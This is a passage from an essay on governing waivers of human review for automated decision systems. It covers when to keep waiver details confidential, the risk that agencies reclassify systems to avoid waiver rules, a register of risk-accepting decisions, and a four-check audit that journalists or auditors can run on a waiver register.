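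Publishing the details of a waiver can help people exploit the system. If the benefits office announced that nobody checks claims below $50, some people might submit false claims for $49. The office could keep that threshold confidential and still publish the number of waivers, the types of decision they cover and the estimated errors. A company could likewise withhold details that would help attackers. But secrecy can also be used to hide embarrassing facts, so an outside auditor should see the full record and confirm that the public version is fair. Congress took a similar approach when it allowed notices of autonomous weapons waivers to include a classified annex.

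Stricter waiver requirements could leave claimants with less protection, because each new requirement gives agencies more reason to reclassify a system instead of seeking a waiver. Reclassification already takes US civilian agencies less work, and it is the hardest drawback to control. The agencies' record around the April 2026 deadline is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it.

Applying the same scrutiny to every decision that removes a safeguard is better than making waivers easier, which also makes reviews easier to drop. NASA's rules cover the many decisions that accept risk without anyone describing them that way, such as relaxing a requirement or cutting a promised test. Managers have to justify these just as they would an explicit acceptance of risk. In AI oversight, the register would include reclassifications, pilots and permission settings that let an agent work without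 approval. An organisation would have to set a minimum level of risk for inclusion, or employees would need to register every minor change to their coding tools.

### An audit test for outsiders

A journalist, auditor or claimants' group could test a waiver register with four checks. The warning signs below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

| Check | What to count | Warning sign |
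|---|---|---|
| Expired | Waivers past their end date while the system still runs without the review | Any that are more than a month late |
| Renewed unchanged | Renewals that repeat the old risk estimate without new evidence | More than half of renewals |
| Refused or withdrawn | Requests refused, and waivers ended early | None among 30 or more requests |
| Reversible | Days needed to restore full human review | Longer than it takes for serious harm to occur |

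The auditor should first check whether the register is complete. One way is to choose ten AI systems from the organisation's inventory or contracts and ask who reviews their outputs. If the rules require a person to review a system's outputs, but nobody does and the register has no entry for it, the other results will make the organisation look better than it is.

The auditor should check how long each expired waiver is overdue, as well as the share of waivers that have expired. A waiver that is three days late may reflect a holiday, but one that is five months late suggests that nobody enforces the dates. An unchanged renewal may be harmless if a new sample found the same error rate. The auditor should ask for that sample, because a risk estimate copied from the previous form doesn't show that the risk is unchanged.

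An organisation that reviews waiver requests carefully may still have no refusals on record. If it normally refused one request in ten, it would still approve ten in a row about 35% of the time, but 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Managers may also have dropped weak requests before submitting them, so the auditor should ask to see drafts and abandoned requests. Withdrawing a waiver early is a good sign if a trigger worked as planned, but frequent early withdrawals suggest that the organisation approves waivers too readily.

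For the last check, the auditor picks one waiver and asks the organisation to restore full review for a week. The organisation has to find enough trained people, give them access to the files and keep the software from acting until they finish. The auditor also slips in made-up cases with known errors to see whether the reviewers catch them. In the benefits office, full review means about 1,000 decisions each working day. If the office can find only three caseworkers, each with seven hours a day for reviews, they can check about 126 of those decisions.
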